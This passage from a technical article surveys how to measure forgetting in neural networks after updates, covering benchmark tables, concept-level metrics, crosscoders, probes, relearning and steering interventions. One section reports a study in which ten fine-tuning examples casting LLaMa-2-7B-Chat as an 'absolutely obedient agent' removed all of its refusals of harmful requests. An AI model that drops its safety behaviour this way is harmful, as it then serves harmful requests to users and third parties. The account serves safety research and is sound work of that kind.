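| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
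| Reasoning, large dataset of code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, large dataset of mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of these models forgot a modest amount and gained about as much or more. The worst results came from heavy training on one subject. Larger models generally forgot less. In the s1.1 family, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion parameters to 3.9% with 32 billion. Models trained on worked solutions forgot about as much as those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

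Losses and gains of one or two percent may be mostly noise. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, forgot 1.3% and gained 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect its training left it largely unchanged.

In some cases, the average barely changes even though the model loses some answers and gains others. On liberal arts questions, for example, instruction tuning moved the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's estimated knowledge from 78.6% to 78.9%, but the model lost 5.3% of the answers and gained 5.6%.

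Forgetting also varied a great deal by subject. Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 5.9% of answers in science and technology, 20.6% in general knowledge and 25.3% in culture. OpenMath2 lost 49.9% in culture, where the most it could have lost was 79.1%. But "culture" here consists of only two tests, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films, so these figures don't establish that post-training (the training that follows pre-training) damages cultural knowledge most. "General knowledge" is also a loose category, since it includes a test of counting objects. A developer can't use the figures for either category to judge whether a model has kept its knowledge of, say, Indian festivals.

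Some of the losses also come from how a model presents its answer. Models trained on code sometimes wrote the right answer inside a program, where the scoring software missed it. The researchers measured far more forgetting when they gave the code models a chat-style prompt instead of worked examples. They accept that F_true may include knowledge that a model still has but the test failed to draw out.

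### Why a question is not a concept

Most questions involve several concepts. To say which of four dog breeds was bred to hunt hares, a model needs the concepts *beagle*, *hare* and *hunting*, and must also follow the test's format. If its answer flips, any of these could be the reason. An evaluator can attribute the flip to *beagle* only if answers to other questions about beagles flip too and answers to questions about hares don't.

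Counting by concept also requires a rule for how many lost answers make a lost concept. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a series of facts, tested each with several questions, and looked closely at the facts on which the model failed every question. That rule is clear but doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a model that knows nothing about a concept would still get at least one of ten four-option questions right 94% of the time. The three damaged concepts in the example kept two right answers each, slightly fewer than guessing would produce. Even when a model fails every question, it may only be unable to retrieve the fact. In that study, 225 of the 327 wrong answers about such facts contained material from facts the model had learned later.

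### Invented concepts with known facts

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, measured forgetting concept by concept. They define a concept as an abstraction that captures the shared features of a class of things. Each concept has a list of facts, such as "a dog has four legs".

Nobody can say exactly what a language model has already learned about a real concept such as *dog*, so the researchers built FICO, a dataset of invented concepts. They took 500 concrete concepts from THINGS and 500 abstract ones, such as *love*, from a list of words rated for concreteness. They looked up facts about each in ConceptNet and had GPT-5 replace the real name with a made-up one. If *dog* became "zorvel", for example, the model might have to complete "A zorvel has the ability to" with "run". The facts therefore resemble those about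 real things, but the model can't have learned them in advance. The test sentences are worded differently from the training sentences, so the model can't complete them just by memorising the training sentences.

The researchers first trained a model on the FICO facts, then on biographies of fictional people, which are unrelated to the concepts. They mainly used GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, and repeated the work with Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

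They measured learning and forgetting with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. If *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the correct completion before training, after the first stage and after the second, then for each fact

learning = s₁ − s₀

forgetting = s₁ − s₂

The figures for a concept are the averages over its facts. Suppose the scores for three facts about zorvels were:

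| Fact | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | Learning | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can run | 4 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Has four legs | 5 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Lives in a kennel | 3 | 16 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| *Zorvel* (average) | 4 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 6 |

The concept's forgetting is 6, but most of it comes from the kennel. An average over a concept can hide uneven losses, just as an average over a dataset can, so the evaluator should keep the result for each fact.

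Yao and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that the model learned and forgot some far more than others, although its training was the same for all of them. This is direct evidence that one update can affect concepts very differently, even when none of them is related to the new material.

They also report that the concepts the model learned most strongly were the ones it forgot most. This finding is less secure, because *s*₁ appears in both formulas. A concept that happens to score high after the first stage will show a lot of learning and a lot of forgetting. Even if the three scores were unrelated but equally variable, learning and forgetting would have a correlation of 0.5. Supporting the claim would require either showing that the correlation is higher than this overlap alone would produce, or measuring *s*₁ separately for each formula, with different test sentences.

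Another weakness of logits is that only the differences between them matter, since adding the same number to every word's score leaves the model's output unchanged. If the score for "run" falls from 15 to 12 while its closest rival falls from 9 to 4, "run" has become more probable, but the formula gives a forgetting value of 3. Yao and colleagues also report results in log-probabilities, which avoid this problem. Even when a word's probability does fall, the model may still answer the same questions correctly. The study shows that concepts weaken to different degrees, but not how many the models lost.

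These concepts are also very new to the model, which was trained on them shortly before the second stage, in sentences built from templates. A model of normal size, by contrast, has been trained on text that mentions dogs in millions of different contexts. Older and better-connected concepts may well be harder to damage. The largest model had eight billion parameters, and Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting tends to decrease as models get larger.

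### Concept circuits

Yao and colleagues also looked for each concept inside the model. They treated the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. An algorithm scored how much each edge contributed to predicting the facts about a concept. They then added edges, starting with the highest-scoring, until the resulting graph achieved at least 70% of the full model's performance on the concept. They called this graph a concept circuit.

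The 70% threshold is a rule of thumb. A threshold of 80% gave similar results, but thresholds of at least 90% often gave circuits too large to interpret. A circuit can therefore leave out a good deal of what the model does with a concept. The circuit also depends on the list of facts, just as a probe depends on its examples.

The shape of a concept's circuit is correlated with how much the model learns and forgets the concept. The researchers measured each circuit's density, which is the number of its edges divided by the number it could have had. In GPT-2 Large, density had a rank correlation of 0.45 with learning and 0.46 with forgetting. For random graphs, no measure of shape had a correlation as high as 0.08. In the three newer models, the correlation between density and forgetting was between 0.39 and 0.42. A correlation of 0.46 means that density accounts for about a fifth of the variation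 in the ranking, which is too little to predict how much a particular concept will be forgotten. The similarity of the figures for learning and forgetting also suggests that density may simply reflect how strongly the model held the concept after the first stage, which raises both.

Still, density proved useful in practice. Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent facts about the real world, then trained it on the fictional biographies while repeating some of the earlier material. With no repetition, its accuracy on the earlier facts fell to 1.9%. Repeating a random 1% of the material raised this to 11.8%, and repeating the 1% with the densest circuits raised it to 22.5%. The advantage shrank with more repetition. When they repeated half of the material, accuracy was 86.5% with selection by density and 82.5% with random selection. They tested only one small model on one dataset, but they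 measured correct answers rather than logits.

### Whether similar concepts are most at risk

If new training mainly damaged concepts similar to the new material, an evaluator could save much work by testing only those. Yao and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern. They trained a model on each concept together with 100 others, which were either the most similar to it, moderately similar or the least similar. GPT-2 Large gave the correct completions an average probability of 0.58 when the other concepts were the most similar, 0.67 when they were moderately similar and 0.76 when they were the least similar. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (0.78, 0.85 and 0.89). The effect remained when the concepts' facts had no words in common. Similar concepts also shared more of their circuits, which may be why they interfere with each other.

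But this experiment taught the model all the concepts at once, so it measured how well a model learns a concept alongside similar ones, not whether a later update damages a concept the model already has. Jin and Ren (2024) tested the effect of later updates in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* and found that similarity made almost no difference. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with public training data, separately on each of 85 tasks. After each one, they measured forgetting on about 140,000 documents from the original training data as the rise in log perplexity, which indicates how much worse the model had become at predicting the text. Every measure they used of similarity between a task and a document had a correlation with forgetting between −0.1 and 0.1.

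The two results are compatible because whole documents are much coarser units than concepts, and similarity between two documents is weak evidence about any one concept in them. Until someone runs the second kind of test on concepts, evaluators shouldn't assume that distant concepts are safe.

Past updates are a better guide. Jin and Ren modeled forgetting as the product of two numbers, one for how easily the model forgets a document and one for how much forgetting a task causes. This accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting, so a model largely forgets the same documents whatever it learns. Using records of earlier fine-tuning runs and results on 30 examples from a new run, they could predict which other examples the model would forget. On questions with right and wrong answers, their best F1 score was 0.58, compared with 0.06 for guessing. A developer who updates a model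 regularly could use such records to decide which concepts to test first. The pattern was more complicated in newer and more capable models, so the predictions may be less accurate for them.

### Measuring forgetting after accuracy reaches zero

Once a model gets every question about a concept wrong, its accuracy on that concept cannot fall further. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) proposes six measures that can still vary at that point. They apply to classifiers that assign a probability to each class. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

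In the paper's example, two models have to choose between four classes, and the first class is correct. Model A gives the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01. Model B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both are wrong, but A only just. In the table, *p* is the probability of the correct class, *r* is its rank and *C* is the number of classes:

| Measure | Formula for one picture | Model A | Model B |
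|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion margin | 1 + p − highest probability | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label rank | 1 − (r − 1)/(C − 1) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | 1 − ln r / ln C | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | (C − r)/((C − 1) × r) | 0.33 | 0 |
| True-label confidence | p | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalised KL | 1 − min(−ln p, ln C)/ln C | 0.47 | 0 |

The margin and the three ranks equal 1 for any right answer, however low the model's confidence, so they don't change until the model makes a mistake. Confidence can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 while the answer is still right, so it could serve as an early warning. Normalised KL can also fall while the answer is still right, but it is zero whenever *p* is no better than a random guess.

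Anwar and colleagues tested the measures on an image classifier that learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in five groups of 20. In 31 cases, accuracy on a class had fallen to zero. Confidence barely distinguished these cases, since the middle half of the values lay between 0 and 0.01. The middle half of the margins ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, which the researchers take as a sign of different degrees of forgetting. That interpretation is doubtful because when *p* is almost zero, the margin is 1 minus the highest probability, so it mostly measures how sure the model was of its wrong answer.

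The rank is more promising. Its median was 0.65, which puts the correct class at about 36th out of 100, but this needs a baseline too. If the classifier had outputs for all 100 classes from the start, then after training on two groups it had never seen examples of 60 of them. A forgotten class could score 0.61 just by ranking above those 60, even if it came last among the 40 that the model had learned.

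The measures helped reduce forgetting. Anwar and colleagues used recent trends over three rounds of training to decide which old classes the model should practise. Final accuracy was 41.1% when they used trends in log rank, compared with 34.8% when they used trends in accuracy. The ordinary training loss worked about as well as log rank, so the benefit seems to come from using a graded measure rather than from these six in particular.

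An evaluator can use the same measures on a language model if the model's probabilities for the answer options are available. For the three concepts that fell to two out of ten, the evaluator could check how much probability the model still gives the correct option. An average well above 25% would suggest that some knowledge remains. The evaluator would be wise to ask the same kind of questions about a few invented concepts too, because a model may favour the correct option for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as the option's length. A test in the middle of training could also record a loss that later disappears. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a collapse in accuracy on old facts that reverses once the model has learned the new ones.

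## Telling a lost concept from one that is hard to read

In the dog-breed example, accuracy on beagles fell from 90% to 46%. The model's representations may no longer distinguish beagles from other dogs, or they may still do so in a form that the rest of the model has stopped reading correctly. An evaluator needs to know which, because the second kind of damage is often much easier to repair.

### What can happen to a feature

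Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain forgetting by what happens to individual features. Following the linear representation hypothesis, they treat a layer's activations as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

a = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature's vector, and each f is its strength in the input. Later layers measure a feature as in the earlier superposition example, except that the readout vector r can differ from φ. New training can change a feature's vector in two basic ways, by rotating it or by changing its length.

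If the *beagle* vector rotates towards the *boxer* vector, the two overlap, and each feature interferes with measurements of the other. If the *beagle* vector shrinks, the feature weakens, and if the vector's length reaches zero, the layer no longer encodes the feature.

The readout can also fail while the feature is intact. Suppose the *beagle* vector rotates from (1, 0) to (0, 1), no other feature lies in the new direction, and the readout stays at (1, 0). The measured strength of *beagle* drops from 1 to 0, although the layer represents beagles as clearly as before. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. Changing the readout to (0, 1) restores the measured strength to 1.

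To express how cleanly a layer represents a feature, they use its allocated capacity, a measure from earlier work on superposition:

C₁ = (φ₁·φ₁)² / [(φ₁·φ₁)² + (φ₁·φ₂)² + (φ₁·φ₃)² + …]

With only two features, it works out like this:

| The two vectors | φ₁·φ₁ | φ₁·φ₂ | C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles, both of length 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 degrees apart, both of length 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
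| 60 degrees apart, the first halved | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Halving the first vector also raises the second feature's capacity from 0.8 to 0.94, which partly offsets the first feature's loss. If the vectors are at right angles, a feature can fade without losing capacity.

Low capacity is a reason to suspect that a concept has been lost, but doesn't prove it. Masip and colleagues go too far when they write that later layers can't make up for lost capacity, and that a perfect linear readout requires a feature to be at right angles to all others. For example, if *beagle* is at (1, 0) and *boxer* is at (0.5, 0.87), they are 60 degrees apart, yet the readout (1, −0.58) separates them perfectly, giving 1 for *beagle* and 0 for *boxer*. If *beagle* is halved, doubling the readout brings its output back to 1, though it also doubles any noise. But when a layer has more features than units, no set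 of linear readouts can separate all of them.

Masip and colleagues used a small artificial model, whose features they had chosen, to study when features change. Ordinary gradient descent does not change features that a new task never activates, though weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, can still shrink them. Features that both tasks activate can change. When the tasks shared all their features, the model lost 21% of its original accuracy if the features meant the same thing for both tasks, 33% if they meant the opposite, and 36% if they were irrelevant to the new task's answers.

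That last figure suggests that concepts may be at risk when they keep appearing in the fine-tuning data without affecting the labels. If a team fine-tunes a model to count dogs, most of the pictures will show some breed, but the training doesn't reward the model for telling breeds apart. If the result carries over to real models, an evaluator should test breeds early.

The same experiment shows why the evaluator should try a new readout before concluding that a concept is lost. In the 21% case, a newly trained probe lost almost nothing. The old readout had misread the features because they had become longer than the vectors it was set for. When the features had opposite meanings, however, a new probe lost 16% even though the vectors had grown and their capacity had increased. Capacity and probe accuracy can therefore diverge in either direction.

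### Crosscoders

Nobody knows the features of a real model in advance. Training one sparse autoencoder on the old model and another on the new one doesn't solve this, because two such dictionaries differ even when the model is the same. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for several models at once. For an old and a new model, it computes

f = g(W_old a_old + W_new a_new + b)

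â_old = D_old f + c_old

â_new = D_new f + c_new

Both models process the same picture, and their activations, a_old and a_new, together produce a single list of latents, f. The function g keeps most of the latents at zero. Each model has its own decoder, D, which approximately rebuilds that model's activations from the shared list. A latent for beagles therefore has one activation per picture but two vectors, one in each decoder. Comparing the two vectors shows what the update did to the feature.

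The simplest comparison is of length. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

R_old = ‖d_old‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

R_old is the length of d_old, the latent's vector in the old model, divided by the sum of the lengths of d_old and d_new, its vector in the new model. A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the old one does. If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.3, R_old is 0.75 and the feature is weaker in the new model. The ratio uses only the vectors' lengths, so it doesn't detect rotation.

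This measure can make a concept look lost when it isn't. Many crosscoders use an L1 penalty, like the sparsity penalty of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that it produces two kinds of false difference. The penalty can push a latent's vector to zero for a model that uses the feature. It can also split a shared feature into two latents, one for each model, that point in the same direction. An evaluator would then see a *beagle* latent that exists only in the old model and might not notice its twin in the new one. Crosscoders that keep only the largest activations mostly avoid both problems, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) use that design for this reason. Standard crosscoders may also miss a real loss, because they favour shared features. *Cross-Architecture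 Model Diffing with Crosscoders* points out that a latent lowers the training loss more if it helps to reconstruct both models' activations.

Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to follow a small vision transformer through five tasks. Each task was to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes, starting with dogs and trucks, and had its own readout. For each task, they tracked the five latents that best predicted the labels and that the readout relied on most. Accuracy on old tasks fell as the model learned new ones. The overlap between these latents stayed fairly stable, but their vectors, which had grown while the model learned their task, shrank during later tasks.

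To test whether misalignment was the cause, Masip and colleagues built a new readout from the features' current vectors, weighted by how important each feature had originally been. This restored accuracy on dogs and trucks but barely helped with the other tasks, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. That conclusion is plausible but not secure, because they built the readout by formula and a trained probe might have recovered more. Their crosscoder also used a small L1 penalty, which could have artificially shortened some vectors. In a second version of the experiment, where one readout had to handle all ten classes, the features faded less and overlapped more. They call their results preliminary.

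The most important feature for telling dogs from trucks seemed to respond to the background, and other leading features responded to asphalt or grass. If the asphalt feature survives an update, the model has kept the concept *asphalt*, which may be all it ever used to recognise trucks. An evaluator who tracks a feature across versions still has to check what it responds to.

### Five possible outcomes

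*Lost or Hidden?* describes a different procedure, which keeps the old model's dictionary and translates the new model's representations to fit it. It has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the old model's representations of the old task's training pictures, and don't change it afterwards.
2. List the active latents. A latent counts as switched on for a picture if it exceeds its own average, and as active if it is switched on for at least 5% of the pictures.
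3. Run the same pictures through the new model, feed the results into the old autoencoder, and see which latents are still active.
4. Fit a linear map that turns the new model's representations into the old model's, and run the autoencoder again on the translated representations.
5. For each latent that is still missing, train a classifier to predict from the new model's representations whether the latent would have responded in the old model.

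The linear map in the fourth step minimises

average over the old task's pictures of ‖W h_new + b − h_old‖²

where h_new and h_old are the two models' representations of the same picture. The researchers fit it on training pictures and apply it to test pictures. Fitting it requires the old model but no labels.

The study treats each active latent as a stand-in for a concept and sorts these concepts into five groups:

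| Outcome | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|
| Retained | The latent is still active in the new model |
| Seemingly deleted | It was active in the old model but isn't in the new one |
| Recovered | It was seemingly deleted but is active again after translation |
| Decodable | Translation doesn't bring it back, but the classifier has an F1 score above zero |
| Lost | Translation doesn't bring it back, and the classifier's F1 score is exactly zero |

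"Seemingly deleted" is a provisional label, and the last three groups sort these latents by what turned out to have happened to them. A latent can easily get this label because the old autoencoder reads each feature along its old direction. Even a harmless rotation of the whole space would make many latents seem deleted.

The researchers tested ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes, and tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into either two or ten tasks of 20 classes. They compared plain training with three methods meant to reduce forgetting. Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep giving its old outputs while it learns the new task. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. DER++ stores some of the old examples and mixes them into the new training. These are the accuracies on split CIFAR-10,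 in percent:

| Method | Old task, before | Old task, after | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3 | 66.9 | 96.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 91.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| EWC | 72.3 | 46.1 | 89.0 |
| DER++ | 93.4 | 85.6 | 96.5 |

More latents seemed deleted under plain training and EWC than under the other two methods. Translation recovered many of them, and with Learning without Forgetting on the two-task version of tiny-ImageNet, almost none were still missing. One recovered latent responded to bison on grass both before and after the second task, though its top nine pictures after that task included a new one of a girl in a sombrero.

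The methods rank differently by outputs than by latents. EWC had the worst accuracy on the old task, yet its missing latents were easier to decode than those of DER++, which had kept most of its accuracy. This may be partly a selection effect, since DER++ lost fewer latents and those may have been the difficult cases. Still, the gap is a good reason not to infer the state of a model's representations from its answers. Over ten tasks, decodability declined steadily under plain training and DER++ but hardly changed under Learning without Forgetting.

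### Why no concept counted as lost

None of the latents that the researchers examined met the test for "lost", but that test is almost impossible to meet. It requires an F1 of zero, which happens only if the classifier doesn't correctly identify any of the pictures that activate the latent. Suppose a latent responds to 100 of 1,000 test pictures, and the classifier tosses a coin for each picture. It will flag about 500 pictures, including about 50 of the right ones, for an F1 of about 0.17. The study's definition would count this latent as decodable, even though the classifier was only guessing.

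A low F1 doesn't show that a concept is nearly lost, either, because F1 is low for rare things unless the classifier is very accurate. If a latent responds to 40 pictures in 1,000, a classifier that gets 75% of the 40 and 75% of the rest right has an F1 of only 0.19. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on pictures the latent responds to and the accuracy on the rest, so guessing scores 50%. One of the study's decodable latents had an F1 of 0.28 but a balanced accuracy of 75%. Another had an F1 of 0.44 and a balanced accuracy of 88%. An evaluator should use balanced accuracy, or compare F1 with the score for guessing.

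The linear map is fitted on the old task's pictures, using thousands of examples of what the old model computed, so some of the recovered information may come from the fitting rather than from the new model. To check this, an evaluator could fit the same kind of map to a network that never learned the old task. If that also recovers half of the latents, recovering half from the updated model is no evidence that it kept them. The map can also make a concept seem lost when it is only badly translated. The fitting minimises the average error over all pictures, so a concept that appears in very few of them hardly affects the result.

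*Lost or Hidden?* answers some of these objections. The researchers agree that the boundary of "lost" isn't absolute and that a very low F1 may mean a concept is barely recoverable. They chose zero because it is clear and doesn't require picking a threshold, but they accept that a badly degraded concept can amount to a partial loss in practice. They defend the linear map by pointing out that readouts in this field are normally linear. A small nonlinear network in its place usually did slightly worse and never restored more than three additional concepts. They answer the complaint that latents aren't real concepts by noting that latents need no labels and that the pictures activating a latent resembled one another much more than chance would predict. The main results also held when they varied the autoencoder's settings and the threshold for an active latent.

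These replies make the method credible for the networks in the study, but a ResNet-18 that has learned ten classes of tiny pictures is far from a foundation model. In the study, the old task's data covered everything the researchers wanted to check. A foundation model has no such dataset, so an evaluator would have to fit the map on a sample of pictures that may contain few or no beagles. The finding that most forgetting was an approximately linear change in the representations may hold for larger models, but this study can't establish that.

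### New readouts for old representations

Evidence that measuring outputs overestimates forgetting is older than either of these methods. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* gives a simple example. Shuffling the order of a layer's units without adjusting the readout to match makes accuracy collapse, although the layer contains the same information as before.

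In one of its experiments, a network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five. The network's accuracy on the first five fell from about 85% to 64%, while a new linear probe's fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In another, a network learned CIFAR-100 in ten stages of ten classes. By the end, its accuracy on the first ten classes had dropped from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a new probe got 64.8% right.

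In the first experiment, a probe on the network's first block, which computes only simple visual patterns, provides a baseline. It was right 63.5% of the time before the second task and 64.6% afterwards. The later blocks therefore added 22.3 points before the second task and 15.5 points after it. By this measure, the network lost about 30% of what its deeper layers had contributed, which is a considerably larger loss than a fall of 5.7 points suggests, but much smaller than its outputs suggested.

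Restoring access doesn't always take a full set of training data. For a network trained with a different loss, the researchers stored five random pictures of each class, averaged their representations, and assigned each test picture to the class with the nearest average. At the end of the ten stages, this method correctly classified 48.0% of the test pictures from the first ten classes, without further training the network.

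### Spurious forgetting in language models

A language model has no separate readout for each task that a researcher can replace, so recovery experiments usually retrain the model itself briefly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that doing a task takes both knowledge and what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. They call forgetting spurious when the model loses only the alignment.

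To tell a lost concept from one that is hard to read, researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a place of work. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, and then on questions and answers about the same 100,000. The second stage taught the model to answer questions but gave it no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in the earlier training. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original 100,000 people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

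The researchers then trained the damaged model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. At the end of the last stage, this retraining raised its accuracy from about 20% to 96% on the test questions. Since the facts were random, the model couldn't have worked out one person's birthday from another's. It must have kept nearly all of the facts while losing the ability to produce them. This is the most convincing recovery experiment described here because the retraining couldn't have supplied the answers.

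That was a lot of retraining, though, since half of the old questions is about 300,000. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, an early chatbot model, on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient agent, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. Training it on only ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the share back to about 99%. They conclude that the safety training had survived. They may be right, but refusing is a simple habit that a model might learn from ten examples even without earlier safety training. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score, so the score doesn't show whether the model had regained its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

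Sometimes a skill even returns without retraining on the old material. When Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on eight tasks in turn, its accuracy on an earlier task occasionally dropped to zero, then rose again while the model was learning a different task.

Zheng and colleagues trace the sudden collapse to the first steps of new training. The weight changes in those steps lay in nearly the same space as the changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions, which suggests that the early steps were undoing those changes. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. Neither method got close to the 96% that retraining showed the model still had, so preventing this kind of damage seems to be harder than repairing it.

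### Whether relearning is faster than learning

A model that relearns a skill quickly may not have kept any of it, because it might have learned the skill just as quickly from scratch. Relearning time is therefore informative only when compared with the time taken to learn the skill the first time. The same problem arose with Hetherington and Seidenberg's early networks.

*Erased, but Not Gone* makes this comparison for networks that had been made to forget one class of pictures. The researchers repeatedly showed each network five pictures of that class and counted the rounds of training until it recognised 90% of new ones. Seven of ten networks that had never learned the class reached 90%, after 44 to 48 rounds. Networks treated with one forgetting method needed 25 to 35 rounds, and those treated with another needed 15 or 16 when they succeeded. The treated networks had evidently kept something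 that the untaught networks lacked.

Networks treated with a third method needed only four or five rounds, but by then they misclassified every picture of every other class. Presumably they had started labeling everything as the relearned class. A relearning test should therefore also measure accuracy on other concepts.

Training a second foundation model on data without beagles would cost too much for this comparison. A cheaper control is to teach the updated model something it never knew, such as a breed that the old model couldn't recognise either, or a set of invented facts. If the model learns the unfamiliar breed from 20 pictures as easily as it relearns *beagle*, quick relearning is no evidence that *beagle* was still there.

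### When hidden information counts as forgotten

Proving that a concept is completely gone is practically impossible. Two different photographs almost never produce identical activations, so a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough labelled examples could extract some trace of nearly any concept from nearly any layer. "Lost" only has a clear meaning relative to a particular kind of readout and amount of data, so an evaluator should state both.

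Whether hidden information matters depends on what the people relying on the model can do to recover it. Someone who asks a chatbot about beagles can't fit a linear map to its activations, so a concept that only such a map can recover is lost to them. The same is true of a company that uses the model through a paid service and has no access to its weights. These users may be able to reword a question or add a few examples, so an evaluator should try both before declaring the concept inaccessible to them.

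The developer who made the update, by contrast, should make the repair if a new readout or a short round of retraining brings *beagle* back, and then test the model again. Until the repair is made, the model can't recognise beagles, so the developer should treat the concept as forgotten and delay the release, even though a repair is possible.

The burden of proof reverses when developers deliberately remove a concept, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. Someone who obtains the weights may be able to retrain the model, so any information that retraining could restore must count as still present.

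For an ordinary update, the evaluator can report both the model's own accuracy and the result of the repair. Suppose the updated model recognises 46% of beagles, and a new linear readout trained on 100 pictures of each breed recognises 86%. A readout trained on the same number of pictures for a breed that the old model couldn't recognise gets 55%. The update has then made *beagle* inaccessible without destroying most of the information. If the new readout had reached only 57%, the evaluator would have no good evidence that anything specific to beagles was left, and should report the concept as lost to linear readouts trained on that much data.

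## Testing whether the model uses the concept

If a new linear readout recognises 86% of beagles, the layer still carries information about beagles, but the model's later layers may not use it. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to dogs and another that responds to beagles, and the next layer gives the beagle unit a weight of zero. A linear readout could recognise every beagle, yet the model would give the same answers if the beagle unit never responded. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

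To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes. This is called an intervention. A negative intervention removes the concept, and a positive one adds it.

### Removing and adding a direction

Take a concept whose direction is v, a vector of length 1. For an activation vector a, the two basic interventions are

removal: a − (a · v) v

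addition: a + αv

where α sets the strength. Researchers usually call the second one steering.

In the earlier example of a layer with two units, the striped pictures were at (4, 7) and (7, 3), the plain ones were at (0, 4) and (3, 0), and v was (0.8, 0.6). Removal moves both (4, 7) and (0, 4) to (−1.92, 2.56), and both other pictures to (1.08, −1.44). The later layers then get no information about which pictures are striped. But every picture now scores 0 along v, instead of 2.4 or 7.4, so the later layers receive input unlike anything they normally get. If the output changes, this unusual input may be the reason.

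A gentler version sets each picture's score to the average, 4.9, instead of zero. The pictures then move to (2, 5.5) and (5, 1.5), each halfway between a striped picture and a plain one. Addition can also move pictures too far if α is too large. With α = 5, the plain picture at (0, 4) moves to (4, 7), exactly where a striped one was. With α = 50, it moves to (40, 34), far from any real picture.

### What to compare the effect with

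Almost any change to a network's activations makes it work a little worse, so an evaluator should also test changes of the same size in random directions. These can have sizeable effects too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe's direction to steer the language model OLMo towards or away from story events labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, the probe's direction raised the measure by 23.7 points or lowered it by 17.8. The paper acknowledges that a single random direction is a limited control.

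Two directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) added a stricter control, using random directions that changed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction did. It also tested directions learned from the same examples with shuffled labels. Over 109 settings, the learned directions moved behaviour the intended way by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all the controls stayed near zero.

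Even a direction that has a larger effect than random ones may not represent the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with five random ones of equal length. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer format and zero when the answers were reversed. Perhaps the directions captured something about the form of the answer as well as its meaning, and the two effects cancelled out after the reversal. An evaluator should therefore ask the test questions in more than one format.

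The evaluator also has to measure the effect on everything else. If removing the *beagle* direction lowers the model's score by 40 points on beagles and only one point on teapots, the model probably relied on that direction for beagles in particular. A 40-point drop on both would mean that the intervention had damaged the model's vision generally.

### When a concept counts as erased

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact definition of an erased concept and a method, least-squares concept erasure, for meeting it. A concept is erased from a layer if no linear predictor using that layer's activations does better than always making the same prediction. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation vector.

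Suppose a layer's first unit is 1 for pictures taken outdoors and −1 for pictures taken indoors. The second unit copies the first, then adds 1 for a beagle or subtracts 1 for any other dog:

| Picture | Original | Second unit set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle outdoors | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Other dog outdoors | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Beagle indoors | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
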